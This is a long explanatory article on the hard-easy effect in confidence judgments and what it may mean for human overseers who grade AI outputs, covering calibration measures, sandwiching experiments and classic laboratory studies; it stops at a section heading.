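# The hard-easy effect in people who judge AI outputs

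## How an overseer's confidence is compared with accuracy

In the hard-easy effect, people's confidence in their answers falls less than their accuracy as questions get harder, so they are most overconfident on the hardest questions. Psychologists established the effect mostly in laboratories, with people who answered questions themselves. Whether it also holds for people who judge AI outputs matters because developers use human judgment to check their models, and they need that check most on difficult tasks. Few experiments on such judges have both varied difficulty and recorded confidence, so part of the answer has to be inferred from related results.

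### Why people judge AI outputs

An overseer is a person who judges whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable. Some overseers produce the labels and reward signals that developers use to train models. Others review outputs before anyone acts on them, or grade a model's answers in evaluations that no program can score.

AI systems now produce those outputs by completing longer tasks. Task difficulty is usually measured as the time a human expert needs, the method used in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working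 week. The tasks models can complete are shorter in messy everyday work than in tests. Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those in OpenAI's data on its own internal work.

METR designed most of its older tasks so that a program could score them, but other work still needs human judgment. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR staff scored evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people there still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

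Someone who could not do a week-long task may not be able to judge the result either. Scalable oversight refers to methods for letting people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot reliably judge unaided. Researchers test these methods by sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into an experiment. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, without help from experts, and the result is then scored by experts or against known answers. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get only sound medical advice from a language model. In the full version of this design, the non-experts stop once they are convinced that the model performs well, so overconfident non-experts would stop too early.

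Debate is one method that a sandwiching experiment can test. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and the human overseer, called the judge, decides between them. The comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the probability that a person states for their own answer or verdict being right. Accuracy is the share of answers or verdicts that are right. Over a set of judgments,

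overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy,

and a negative value means underconfidence. An overseer who is 85% confident on average and right 70% of the time is overconfident by 15 points.

Researchers collect confidence in two formats, both described in Merkle's *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*. Subtracting accuracy from confidence means something different in each. In the first format, people choose between two alternatives and then state a confidence between 50% and 100%, since anyone below 50% should have chosen the other alternative. In the second, they make no choice and give a probability from 0% to 100% that a particular alternative is true. For an overseer, that would be the probability that the output is correct.

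Suppose an overseer gives every output in a batch a 5% chance of being correct, and half of them are correct. The overseer has in effect rejected every output with 95% confidence and been right half the time, so their verdicts are overconfident by 45 points. Subtracting the share of correct outputs from the mean probability gives −45 points instead, which looks like extreme underconfidence. Confidence in the verdict is the quantity to use for questions about trust in oversight, and a researcher can calculate it from the 0–100% format by taking the larger of the stated probability and 100% minus that probability.

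Calibration is how closely an overseer's stated confidence matches the share of their judgments that are right at that level of confidence. When a well-calibrated overseer is 80% confident, about 80% of their verdicts are right. Discrimination, a separate quality, is how well an overseer's verdicts or confidence separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, whatever their average level. One common measure is the chance that the overseer gave a randomly picked correct output a higher probability of being correct than a randomly picked incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and perfect separation scores 1.

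The Brier score combines confidence and accuracy in one number. It is the average squared difference between the overseer's stated probability that each output is correct and the outcome (1 if the output is correct, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and an overseer who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

An invented example shows how much calibration and discrimination can differ. Three overseers each judge the same 100 outputs, of which 70 are correct. All three accept any output they think has more than a 50% chance of being correct.

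- Ana gives every output a 70% chance of being correct.
- Ben gives 90% to 60 outputs, of which 54 are correct, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 are correct.
- Cleo gives 60% to every correct output and 55% to every incorrect one.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 70% | 78% | 70% |
| Mean confidence in verdicts | 70% | 78% | 58.5% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0 | −11.5 |
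| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Incorrect outputs accepted | 30 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated but useless as a check, since anyone who knew the model's overall success rate could have assigned 70% to all 100 outputs without reading them. She judges all 30 incorrect outputs to be correct, and each such verdict is called a false acceptance. Ben is exactly as well calibrated as Ana, so his better Brier score comes entirely from discrimination. Cleo's probabilities are badly off, but she ranks every correct output above every incorrect one, which her Brier score barely reflects. Raising her cutoff from 50% to 58% would catch every error.

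An overconfidence figure near zero is weak evidence of good oversight because it may be an average of opposite errors. An overseer who is underconfident by 15 points on the easy half of a batch and overconfident by 15 points on the hard half has an average overconfidence of zero.

### The conjecture as a slope

That last pattern is the hard-easy effect, and a straight line is enough to describe it. Suppose a researcher sorts judgments into levels of difficulty, computes accuracy and mean confidence at each level, and finds that

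mean confidence = a + b × accuracy.

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

overconfidence = a − (1 − b) × accuracy.

The slope of confidence on accuracy, b, is the change in mean confidence for each point of change in accuracy between difficulty levels. If b is 1, overconfidence is the same at every level and there is no hard-easy effect, although the person may still be overconfident. If b is between 0 and 1, overconfidence grows as accuracy falls. If b is 0, confidence is constant, so overconfidence rises by one point for each point that accuracy falls.

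The conjecture about AI oversight is that as outputs get harder to judge, overseers' mean confidence falls by clearly less than their accuracy (b is well below 1), and that overseers are overconfident on the hardest outputs. In the strong form of the conjecture, b is 0, so overseers are on average as confident in their verdicts on the hardest outputs as on the easiest.

Both halves of the conjecture are necessary, because a low slope is a worry only when the starting level is high enough. A very modest overseer with a = 20 and b = 0.6 has a mean confidence of 77% at 95% accuracy and 53% at 55% accuracy. Overconfidence rises from −18 to −2 as the material gets harder, which counts as a hard-easy effect. But this overseer is not overconfident anywhere in that range, and their confidence is closest to their accuracy on the hardest material.

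Here is an invented example with the worrying combination.

| Difficulty level | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 95% | 88% | −7 |
| Moderate | 80% | 83% | +3 |
| Hard | 65% | 78% | +13 |
| Very hard | 55% | 74% | +19 |

From the easiest level to the hardest, accuracy drops by 40 points and confidence by 14, and the best-fitting line has a slope b of about 0.35 and an intercept a of about 55. The overseer shifts from underconfidence to overconfidence as accuracy falls below about 84%. The overseer senses the difficulty, since mean confidence puts the four levels in the right order, but someone who took the 74% confidence at face value would expect about one verdict in four to be wrong on the very hard outputs, when the true rate is 45%.

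Under the definition Merkle uses, a hard-easy effect is a negative covariance between accuracy and overconfidence across tests, which occurs exactly when the slope b is below 1. Merkle also proves that a slope below 1 is very easy to get. People whose confidence is unrelated to the questions show one. People with perfect item-by-item calibration usually do too, because luck changes their score on a short test without changing their confidence. The presence of the effect alone is therefore poor evidence about an overseer. The size of the slope is more informative, provided it comes from many judgments at several levels of difficulty. Merkle notes that two tests are too few to settle even the direction.

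### Tasks, not people

The hard-easy effect is easy to confuse with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who do badly at something tend to overestimate how well they did. The Dunning-Kruger effect involves comparing weak and strong performers on the same tasks, while the hard-easy effect involves comparing easy and hard tasks, so one person working through a set of each is enough to show it.

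If only weak reviewers were overconfident, an organisation could test its reviewers and keep the good ones. But with a hard-easy effect, good reviewers can also be overconfident on tasks they find hard. It can be difficult to tell these two causes apart in data from a real review process. For example, when an organisation sends its difficult cases to specialists, both the reviewers and the difficulty of the tasks change.

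### Difficulty for the answerer, the model and the checker

"Harder" can mean harder for a person to answer, for the model to answer, or for a person to check. The three often differ for the same question.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, which is only a rough guide to how hard the task is for a model. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range.

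An output can be harder or easier to check than to produce. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but checking them takes one multiplication. A model can summarise a 400-page contract in seconds, but a reviewer has to read the contract to know whether the summary leaves out an important clause. Bowman and colleagues made one of their tasks harder for people without changing the questions or the difficulty for the model. They gave participants five minutes to answer questions about a story that ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

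The conjecture concerns how hard outputs are to check and how accurate the overseer's verdicts are. An experimenter who varies only how hard the questions are for the model can produce a hard-easy effect in people who never check anything. Suppose an overseer accepts every output with 85% confidence, and the model is right on 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. The overseer's accuracy is then also 95% and 60%, overconfidence goes from −10 to +25, and b is 0. This matches the strong form of the conjecture exactly, yet checking was no harder in one set than in the other, because this overseer could not do it in either. Relying on the verdicts is still dangerous, but the cause is that the overseer cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all, and stating lower confidence on the hard questions would not change that.

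## Confidence on easy and hard questions in laboratory studies

Participants in the classic laboratory studies answer the questions themselves, so a harder question is one they are more likely to get wrong. This makes the slope of confidence on accuracy easier to interpret for them than for an overseer.

### The two-choice task

Most of the evidence comes from general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, where participants rate their confidence from 50% to 100%. For example, one question in *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) was whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome.

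*Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* (1977), by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, made the hard-easy effect well known. Two of its experiments used tasks that were close to impossible. In one, participants judged whether small drawings were the work of European or Asian children. In the other, they studied stock-market charts and predicted whether each stock would be up or down three weeks later. Participants got 53% of the drawings and 47% of the stocks right, about what they would have got by guessing, according to *Calibration of Probabilities*, a 1976 review of the field by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips. Their mean confidence was 68% on the drawings and 65% on the stocks, according to Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, so they were overconfident by 15 and 18 points. Their confidence was also no guide to which answers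 were right, as the 1976 review found no evidence of calibration in either task.

A little knowledge improved calibration. Two further groups studied ten handwriting samples, then judged whether similar samples came from Europeans or Americans. Only one group's study samples were labeled with the writer's origin. That group got 71% right and was much better calibrated than the other, which got 51% right.

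In the main demonstration, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave general-knowledge questions to 50 graduate students in psychology. They then used the number of correct answers to divide the questions into easy and hard ones and the students into stronger and weaker ones. The stronger students were clearly underconfident on the easy questions, and the weaker students were clearly overconfident on the hard ones. The other two combinations help to separate the effect of question difficulty from that of student ability. Weaker students were slightly underconfident on easy questions, with a mean confidence of 82% and 85% of their answers correct. Stronger students were slightly overconfident on hard questions, with a mean confidence of 71% and 69% of their answers correct.

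Those hard questions were mixed with easier ones in a longer test, and the contrast might have affected people's answers. To check, the experimenters gave 48 new participants a test of 50 hard questions and another 45 a test of 50 easy ones. Calibration was essentially the same as before.

The crossover point is the accuracy, somewhere between hard and easy questions, at which overconfidence turns into underconfidence. According to Plous's summary of the 1977 result, overconfidence is greatest near chance, shrinks as accuracy rises towards 80%, and often becomes underconfidence above that. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) put the crossover at about 75% and attribute most of the hard-easy effect to statistical artefacts.

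### How far confidence falls

In the laboratory, confidence fell as questions got harder, whereas in the strong form of the conjecture about oversight it stays constant. Across 16 experiments and parts of experiments with two-choice questions, Lichtenstein and colleagues report accuracies from 43% to 92%, mean confidence from 65% to 86%, and a correlation of 0.91 between the two. The slope of a best-fitting line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. If the ranges stand in for the spreads, the slope is 0.91 × 21/49, or about 0.4, which means confidence fell by only about 4 points for every 10 that accuracy fell.

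This estimate has a weakness, because in some of these comparisons the experimenters used the same answers to classify questions as hard and to measure overconfidence. A question that participants missed through bad luck counts as hard, which exaggerates overconfidence on the hard set. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, avoided the problem by fixing difficulty in advance. Each of their 500 questions compared two numbers, such as the populations of Las Vegas and Miami, or the dates of two historical events. They assumed that a question is harder when the two numbers are closer together, and classified the 250 questions with the largest ratios as easy. As they intended, participants got more of the easy questions right (81.4%) than the hard ones (57.8%).

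Lichtenstein and Fischhoff calculated a slope, b, for each participant by dividing the difference in mean confidence between the easy and hard sets by the difference in accuracy. Among the 12 participants with no training in judging probabilities, b averaged 0.37 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.68. The participant with the lowest slope was almost equally confident on both sets, but the average participant was more confident on the easy set.

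The slope and the overall averages are enough to reconstruct the line. These 12 people were right 68.4% of the time and had a mean confidence of 74.1%, so with b = 0.37 the intercept a is about 49. Overconfidence is zero where

accuracy = a / (1 − b),

which gives 78%, the crossover that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated for this group. The same line can be tried on the drawings and the stocks, which involved other people and other material. It predicts a mean confidence of 68% at 53% accuracy and 66% at 47% accuracy. The observed figures were 68% and 65%.

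However, the crossover varies between groups of people. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested 15 people previously trained in calibration and eight researchers and assistants who knew the literature on overconfidence. Their crossovers were at 63% and 58%, respectively. Both groups were underconfident overall, but only the researchers had a clearly higher slope, at 0.60, compared with 0.30 for the trained participants. People can apparently learn to lower their confidence on all questions without getting better at recognizing which ones they are more likely to get wrong.

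A different question format moves the crossover much further. Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence*, randomly assigned 150 undergraduates to answer 20 hard, medium or easy questions from the board game Trivial Pursuit, after testing each question's difficulty on 57 other people. Participants had to produce their own answers instead of choosing from options, and they rated their confidence from 0% to 100%.

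| Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 21.0% | 28.5% | +7.5 |
| Medium | 57.5% | 48.0% | −9.5 |
| Easy | 79.0% | 67.6% | −11.4 |

The best-fitting line through these three points has a slope of about 0.66 and crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at an accuracy of roughly 40%. At 57.5% accuracy, the students were underconfident by almost 10 points, whereas the line from the two-choice study would predict overconfidence of about 13 points. One likely reason for the difference is that people who cannot think of an answer to an open question know they have none and can report confidence near zero. People given two options always have an answer to give, and a blind guess is right half the time. An overseer who must accept or reject an output also has two options, so the two-choice results are probably the better guide.

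The overconfidence on hard questions also faded, from an average of about 16 points over the first ten questions to roughly zero over the last ten, even among students who never heard the correct answers during the test. Pulford and Colman think the students noticed how badly they were doing, though the last ten were different questions, which may account for some of the change. If Pulford and Colman are right, their explanation applies best to a reviewer whose whole batch is hard, because doing badly on one item gives little warning about the next when easy and hard items alternate.

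*Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) is the standard review of this literature. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence* summarises the review. In a typical study, people were 80% confident on average but got 65% of the answers right. Overconfidence was the most common result partly because researchers mostly used moderately to very hard questions.

The review found that when answers are grouped by stated confidence, confidence changes more than accuracy does. As stated confidence rises from 50% to 100%, the share of right answers might rise only from 50% to 80%. This can look like the opposite of the hard-easy effect, which appears when answers are grouped by question difficulty and average confidence differs too little between hard and easy sets. Both patterns occur when confidence is only loosely related to being right. Someone who relies on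 an overseer's confidence ratings could therefore read too much into the gap between a very confident verdict and a hesitant one and, in the same data, too little into a small drop in average confidence between two batches.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three meanings of "overconfidence", and difficulty does not affect all three in the same way. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a student believes he got five quiz questions right but got only three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high compared with others. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. For example, when people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

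On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but rank themselves too low relative to others. For example, they rate themselves below the median at juggling and riding a unicycle. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native vegetation of the Amazon. On easy tasks, people tend to underestimate their scores and rank themselves too high.

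Moore and Healy explain the combination by what people know. After a quiz, a person has an imperfect impression of their own score and even less information about other people's. A sensible estimate of one's own score is then a weighted average,

estimate = w × expected score + (1 − w) × impression,

where the expected score is what the person expected before seeing the quiz, and w, between 0 and 1, is larger when the impression is less reliable. The same impression says something about everyone else's score too, since it indicates how hard the quiz was. But it is weaker evidence about them, because it also reflects the person's own luck and skill. The estimate for others therefore stays closer to the original expectation.

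Suppose everybody expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it turns out to be hard and everybody gets 2. Let w, the weight on the expected score, be 1/3 for a person's own score and 2/3 for the scores of others. A person with an accurate impression of 2 then estimates 3 for themselves and 4 for the others. They overestimate their own score by a point and place themselves a point below people who did just as well. If the quiz is easy and everybody gets 8, the estimates are 7 and 6, so the same person underestimates their own score and thinks they beat the rest. In this example, people's estimates of their own scores have a slope of 2/3 on true scores and change from too high to too low at 5, the score they expected beforehand.

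Overestimation is the form of overconfidence that matters most for an overseer, because the danger is that more of their verdicts are wrong than they think. Measuring confidence in single answers cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. A person who is too sure that an answer is right overrates both their performance and the precision of their knowledge. Moore and Healy estimate that about 74% of studies of overestimation measured confidence this way. A researcher could separate the two by asking overseers, after a batch, how many of their verdicts they think were right. The distinction makes little difference to someone who only needs to know how far to trust a verdict.

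Overplacement, the belief that one is better than others, is a poor measure of overestimation. Laboratory results suggest that if an organisation asked reviewers of hard material how they compare with their colleagues, they would answer modestly even while overestimating their own accuracy.

### Outside general-knowledge quizzes

The pattern also appears outside trivia. In three experiments that Perceptronics describes, participants predicted events of the following month, such as election results and sports matches, and stated their confidence. Their calibration was almost the same as on quiz questions of equal difficulty. In a study covered by the 1976 review, three groups judged profiles from the MMPI, a personality test. All three were overconfident overall but underconfident on the easy profiles, with 83% confidence and 87% accuracy.

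*Individual differences in overconfidence*, a more recent paper, extends the list to stock markets and estimates of how long a task will take. It also cites findings that people overestimate the chance of unlikely events, such as injury in a terrorist attack, and underestimate the chance of likely ones, such as surviving influenza. These last findings resemble the hard-easy effect because the estimates stay too close to the middle. They are less direct evidence about oversight, since the people studied were not judging whether an answer was right.

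Perceptual judgments give less consistent results. The older studies, which Lichtenstein and colleagues review, tested only a handful of listeners each. In Clarke's 1960 experiment, five people tried to identify which of five words they had heard through noise, and rated their confidence. They had first taken 12 practice tests and scored their own calibration after each. Every listener looked well calibrated when their results were averaged over all the words, but the average hid a hard-easy effect. Listeners tended to be overconfident about the words that were hard to make out and underconfident about the clearer ones.

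Clarke also varied the loudness of the speech relative to the noise. With four possible words, a given level of confidence meant about the same accuracy whether the noise was strong or weak, so listeners must have lowered their confidence as they made more mistakes. With 16 possible words, they were well calibrated only when the speech was relatively loud and became overconfident as the noise grew stronger, so they did not always adjust well even to a difficulty they could hear. In 1958, Pollack and Decker found no effect of noise on the average calibration of three listeners. But when they analysed easy, medium and hard words separately, stronger noise went with fewer right answers at the same stated confidence. In another experiment, changing the frequencies of the noise lowered accuracy at a given level of confidence for two listeners but not for the third.

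## Why confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

People in the laboratory were less confident on hard questions, but in the two-choice studies their confidence fell by only about 4 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. Psychologists have proposed four main explanations: people report their confidence with random error, they use fixed cut-offs to turn evidence into confidence, hard sets of questions include misleading ones, or people don't know exactly how hard a set is. More than one of these can be true, but they have different implications for how to make an overseer's confidence more reliable on difficult work. Critics add that the usual way of measuring the effect exaggerates it.

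### Random error in stated confidence

A person may have an accurate sense of how likely each answer is to be right but report it imprecisely. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) models stated probabilities this way, as true judgments plus random error. Errors in the two directions don't fully cancel out because the confidence scale has ends. Someone who feels 95% sure can report 15 points too little but at most 5 points too much.

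In an invented example, a person answers 100 hard questions, with a 60% chance of getting each one right, and 100 easy ones, with a 90% chance. The person senses these chances correctly, but half of their confidence reports err upward by 15 points and half err downward by 15. Reports must stay between 50% and 100%, so 45% becomes 50% and 105% becomes 100%. The person therefore reports 50% and 75% equally often on the hard questions, for a mean of 62.5%, and 75% and 100% equally often on the easy ones, for a mean of 87.5%. They are overconfident by 2.5 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 2.5 on the easy ones, and the slope of confidence on accuracy, b, is 25/30, or about 0.83.

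The same 200 answers look quite different when a researcher groups them by stated confidence:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50 hard | 60% |
| 75% | 50 hard, 50 easy | 75% |
| 100% | 50 easy | 90% |

Confidence now looks too extreme, with 10 points of overconfidence at the top of the scale. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and found the same reversal in real data. The judgments looked underconfident when analysed by objective probability and overconfident when analysed by stated probability.

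How much of the hard-easy effect comes from random error depends on the size of the error. Juslin and colleagues estimated its standard deviation at about 14 points, using almost 40,000 responses from their own laboratory. That much error would by itself produce a slope of 0.78, with 6 points of overconfidence at 50% accuracy and 6 points of underconfidence at 100%. The slope in their data was 0.37, so random error accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 1.

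*Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) cites tests by Budescu and colleagues suggesting that reporting errors cannot account for the observed miscalibration. Harvey (1997) objected that people who call overconfidence a statistical artefact seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain.

### Fixed cut-offs

In a model proposed by Ferrell and McGoey (1980) and taken up by Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell (1996), people sense how strongly the evidence favours one answer and use cut-offs to turn that strength into a confidence level. The hard-easy effect appears if they keep the same cut-offs when the evidence becomes less reliable.

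Suppose a person answers each question by going with the majority of five independent clues, each of which has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer. The majority is right 70% of the time when the clues split three to two, 93% of the time when they split four to one, and 99% of the time when all five agree. The person has learned these rates and states them as confidence. Then the clues become more or less reliable, but the person keeps using the old rates.

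| Reliability of each clue | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 97.3% | 91.6% | −5.7 |
| 70% | 83.7% | 83.7% | 0 |
| 55% | 59.3% | 79.2% | +19.9 |

Confidence falls on the harder questions because all five clues agree less often. But when they agree, the person still reports 99% confidence, although five agreeing clues that are each 55% reliable are right only 73% of the time. From the easiest set to the hardest, b is about 0.33, close to the average of 0.37 that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in people without training. Griffin and Tversky gave a related explanation in 1992, that people rely too much on the strength of evidence (here, how many clues agree) and too little on its weight (how reliable the clues are).

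The best evidence for fixed cut-offs is Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's finding that calibration was essentially the same whether hard questions came alone or mixed with easy ones. If people adjusted their cut-offs to the difficulty of a test, they should have been better calibrated when the whole test was hard.

Other evidence suggests that people notice how hard a test is but do not use this knowledge when they rate each answer. In experiments by Gigerenzer and colleagues, which Merkle describes, people guessed fairly accurately how many questions they had got right on tests of varying difficulty, although their confidence in single answers was less accurate. Merkle also warns that "insensitivity to task difficulty" can be just another name for the hard-easy effect. A researcher therefore needs other evidence to show that cut-offs stay fixed, but according to Juslin and colleagues, the effect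 was the main support for the model with fixed cut-offs.

### Misleading questions in hard sets

In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) assumed that people are good judges of how reliable their knowledge is, as long as the questions are a fair sample of the subject. On this view, overconfidence comes from the way experimenters choose questions.

Their theory describes how people answer questions such as whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. They first try to answer from memory, and are certain if they can. Otherwise they look for a cue, a fact that tends to go with a larger population. They try the most reliable cues first and stop at the first one that differs between the two cities. One cue is whether a city has a team in Germany's top soccer league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, when only one of two cities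 had a team, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this from experience picks the city with the team and is 91% confident. If no cue helps, they guess and report 50%.

In a fair sample of such pairs, this person is perfectly calibrated. But suppose a quiz writer picks 30 pairs out of 100, including all nine in which the smaller city has the team, because those are surprising. The other 21 are ordinary. The person is still 91% confident but gets only 21 of the 30 (70%) right, so they are overconfident by 21 points. On a quiz of only ordinary pairs, they would get everything right and be underconfident by 9 points. Their confidence is the same on both quizzes, so b is 0, although they have judged the cue's reliability correctly.

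Juslin and colleagues tested this explanation by reviewing 130 sets of two-choice questions from earlier studies. They counted a set as representative only if the original researchers had defined a natural group of things, such as all the countries in the world, and drawn questions from it at random.

| Question sets | Number of sets | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
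| Selected | 95 | 73% | 64% | +9 |
| Representative | 35 | 73% | 72% | +1 |

People were equally confident on selected and representative sets of questions but got fewer of the selected questions right, as the theory predicts. Griffin and Tversky had objected to earlier results of this kind, arguing that representative questions are just easier. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared selected and representative sets on which people were equally accurate, averaging 65% correct. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected sets and 5 on the representative ones, so selection added to overconfidence even when difficulty was equal, but some overconfidence remained without selection.

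Random sampling does not always remove overconfidence. Griffin and Tversky asked people to compare US states on population, voting rates and education. Participants were overconfident on voting rates and education, where they got only 51% and 49% of the questions right. Dorst gave 200 US residents random pairs from the country's 20 most populous cities and asked which city was larger. Their mean confidence was 79.8%, but they got 68.0% right.

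Dorst suggests that when one question on a topic misleads people, others on that topic are more likely to mislead them too, even in a random sample. He simulated people whose confidence was right on average but noisy, and whose mistakes were independent of one another. Only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had an accuracy of 51.5% or less, whereas his participants got 45.2% of the hard questions right. A model in which some topics are more misleading than others reproduced such low scores more easily, but he thought of applying it only after seeing the data, so its good fit is weaker evidence.

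### Incomplete knowledge of difficulty

The fourth explanation is the weighted average of expectation and impression that Moore and Healy use. If scores and errors follow normal distributions, the weight on the expectation is

w = variance of the error in the impression / (that variance + variance of the scores the person thought possible).

An overseer might expect to be right on about 75% of the items in a batch, with a standard deviation of 10 points between batches. If the error in their impression of how a batch went also has a standard deviation of 10 points, w is 1/2. On average, they will estimate 65% for batches on which they are right 55% of the time and 85% for batches on which they are right 95% of the time, so b is 0.5. If the error's standard deviation is only 5 points, w drops to 1/5 and b rises to 0.8. In both cases, the overseer makes the best use of what they know.

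Moore and Healy tested the idea on 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question quizzes on six topics. Before the quizzes, the students expected to get 5.36 questions right on average.

| Quizzes | Actual score | Estimated score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 |

The slope is about 0.88, much closer to 1 than in the two-choice studies. The students estimated their score on a whole quiz instead of rating single answers, which may explain part of the difference. On the hard quizzes they also had little room to underestimate, because a score cannot go below zero.

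A more specific prediction was that people who were less sure of their score would estimate closer to what they had expected. The students had given a probability for every possible score, so Moore and Healy could measure how unsure each one was. Less certain students overestimated more on hard quizzes and underestimated more on easy ones, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.45. Under this explanation, overestimation should also turn into underestimation at the expected score of 5.36, but it did so at around 7. Moore and Healy think this may be because students had better information about how they did on easy quizzes.

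In the first study in *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017), 183 people guessed the weights of people in ten photographs. A guess counted as right if it was within 40 pounds of the true weight in the easy condition, and within 3 pounds in the hard one. Participants underestimated their scores by 1.9 points out of ten in the easy condition and overestimated them by 1.3 in the hard one. Misleading questions cannot explain this difference, because only the scoring rule changed. In a pretest, people got about 85% right under the easy rule and 15% under the hard one. If the participants did about as well, their estimates of their scores differed between conditions by roughly half as much as the scores themselves.

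### How measurement exaggerates the effect

In the two-choice format, part of the hard-easy effect is unavoidable. Nobody can report less than 50% confidence, so mean confidence is at least 50%, and

overconfidence ≥ 50% − accuracy.

On a confidence scale that runs from 50% to 100%, anyone who is right less than half the time must appear overconfident. Someone who gets 45% right and reports 50% on every question, the lowest rating allowed, is still overconfident by 5 points. Nobody who gets every answer right can appear overconfident, because confidence stops at 100%. A straight line plotting confidence against accuracy from 50% to 100% accuracy therefore cannot have a slope above 1, so random error and careless use of the scale can only push the slope down. In the extreme case, a person who picks confidence ratings at random from the scale averages 75% on every set of questions, which gives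 a slope of 0 and a crossover at 75%.

The limits of the confidence scale require some overconfidence on very hard sets, but much less than researchers usually find. Dorst divided his questions about cities by how many people got them right. On the hard ones, participants were 75.1% confident on average but only 45.2% of their answers were right. The lower limit of the scale accounts for only about 5 points of that 30-point gap.

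Juslin and colleagues also show that luck alone can produce the effect when researchers use the same accuracy figure to measure both difficulty and overconfidence. Suppose a person's true accuracy and mean confidence are both 75% on each of four tests, but through luck they score 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. They look underconfident by 5 points on the two "easy" tests and overconfident by 5 points on the two "hard" ones. The slope of confidence against measured accuracy is 0, although the tests were equally hard and the person was perfectly calibrated.

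Dorst simulated a judge who always knows the exact chance that each answer is right. Among tests on which the judge got 60% right, its mean confidence was 72.7%. Among those on which it got 90% right, mean confidence was 77%. Confidence fell less than accuracy because the judge could tell when a test had harder questions but couldn't predict bad luck.

To remove the double use of accuracy, a researcher can split each set of questions, measuring difficulty on one half and overconfidence on the other. Juslin and colleagues did this with 17 representative sets from their own laboratory. They also subtracted the effect that random error at the ends of the scale should produce. They report slopes of overconfidence on accuracy, and adding 1 turns these into slopes of confidence on accuracy:

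| Data | Slope b |
| --- | --- |
| All 95 selected sets | 0.28 |
| All 35 representative sets | 0.47 |
| The laboratory's 17 representative sets | 0.37 |
| The same 17, corrected for scale ends | 0.59 |
| The same 17, corrected for double use of accuracy | 0.58 |
| The same 17, with both corrections | 0.80 |

With both corrections, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The predicted overconfidence was 3 points at 50% accuracy, and the predicted underconfidence was 6 points at 100%. Juslin and colleagues conclude that most of the classic effect is an artefact, although they advise caution because errors in the two corrections could add up.

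The 95% confidence interval for the corrected slope runs from 0.53 to 1.07, so these data are compatible with either no effect or a considerable one. The corrected sets were also all representative, and an overseer may well see unrepresentative outputs. Luck is a poor explanation for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's slope of 0.37, because they fixed difficulty in advance and used many questions. Random error at the ends of the scale could still have contributed to it.

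### What a slope below 1 can show

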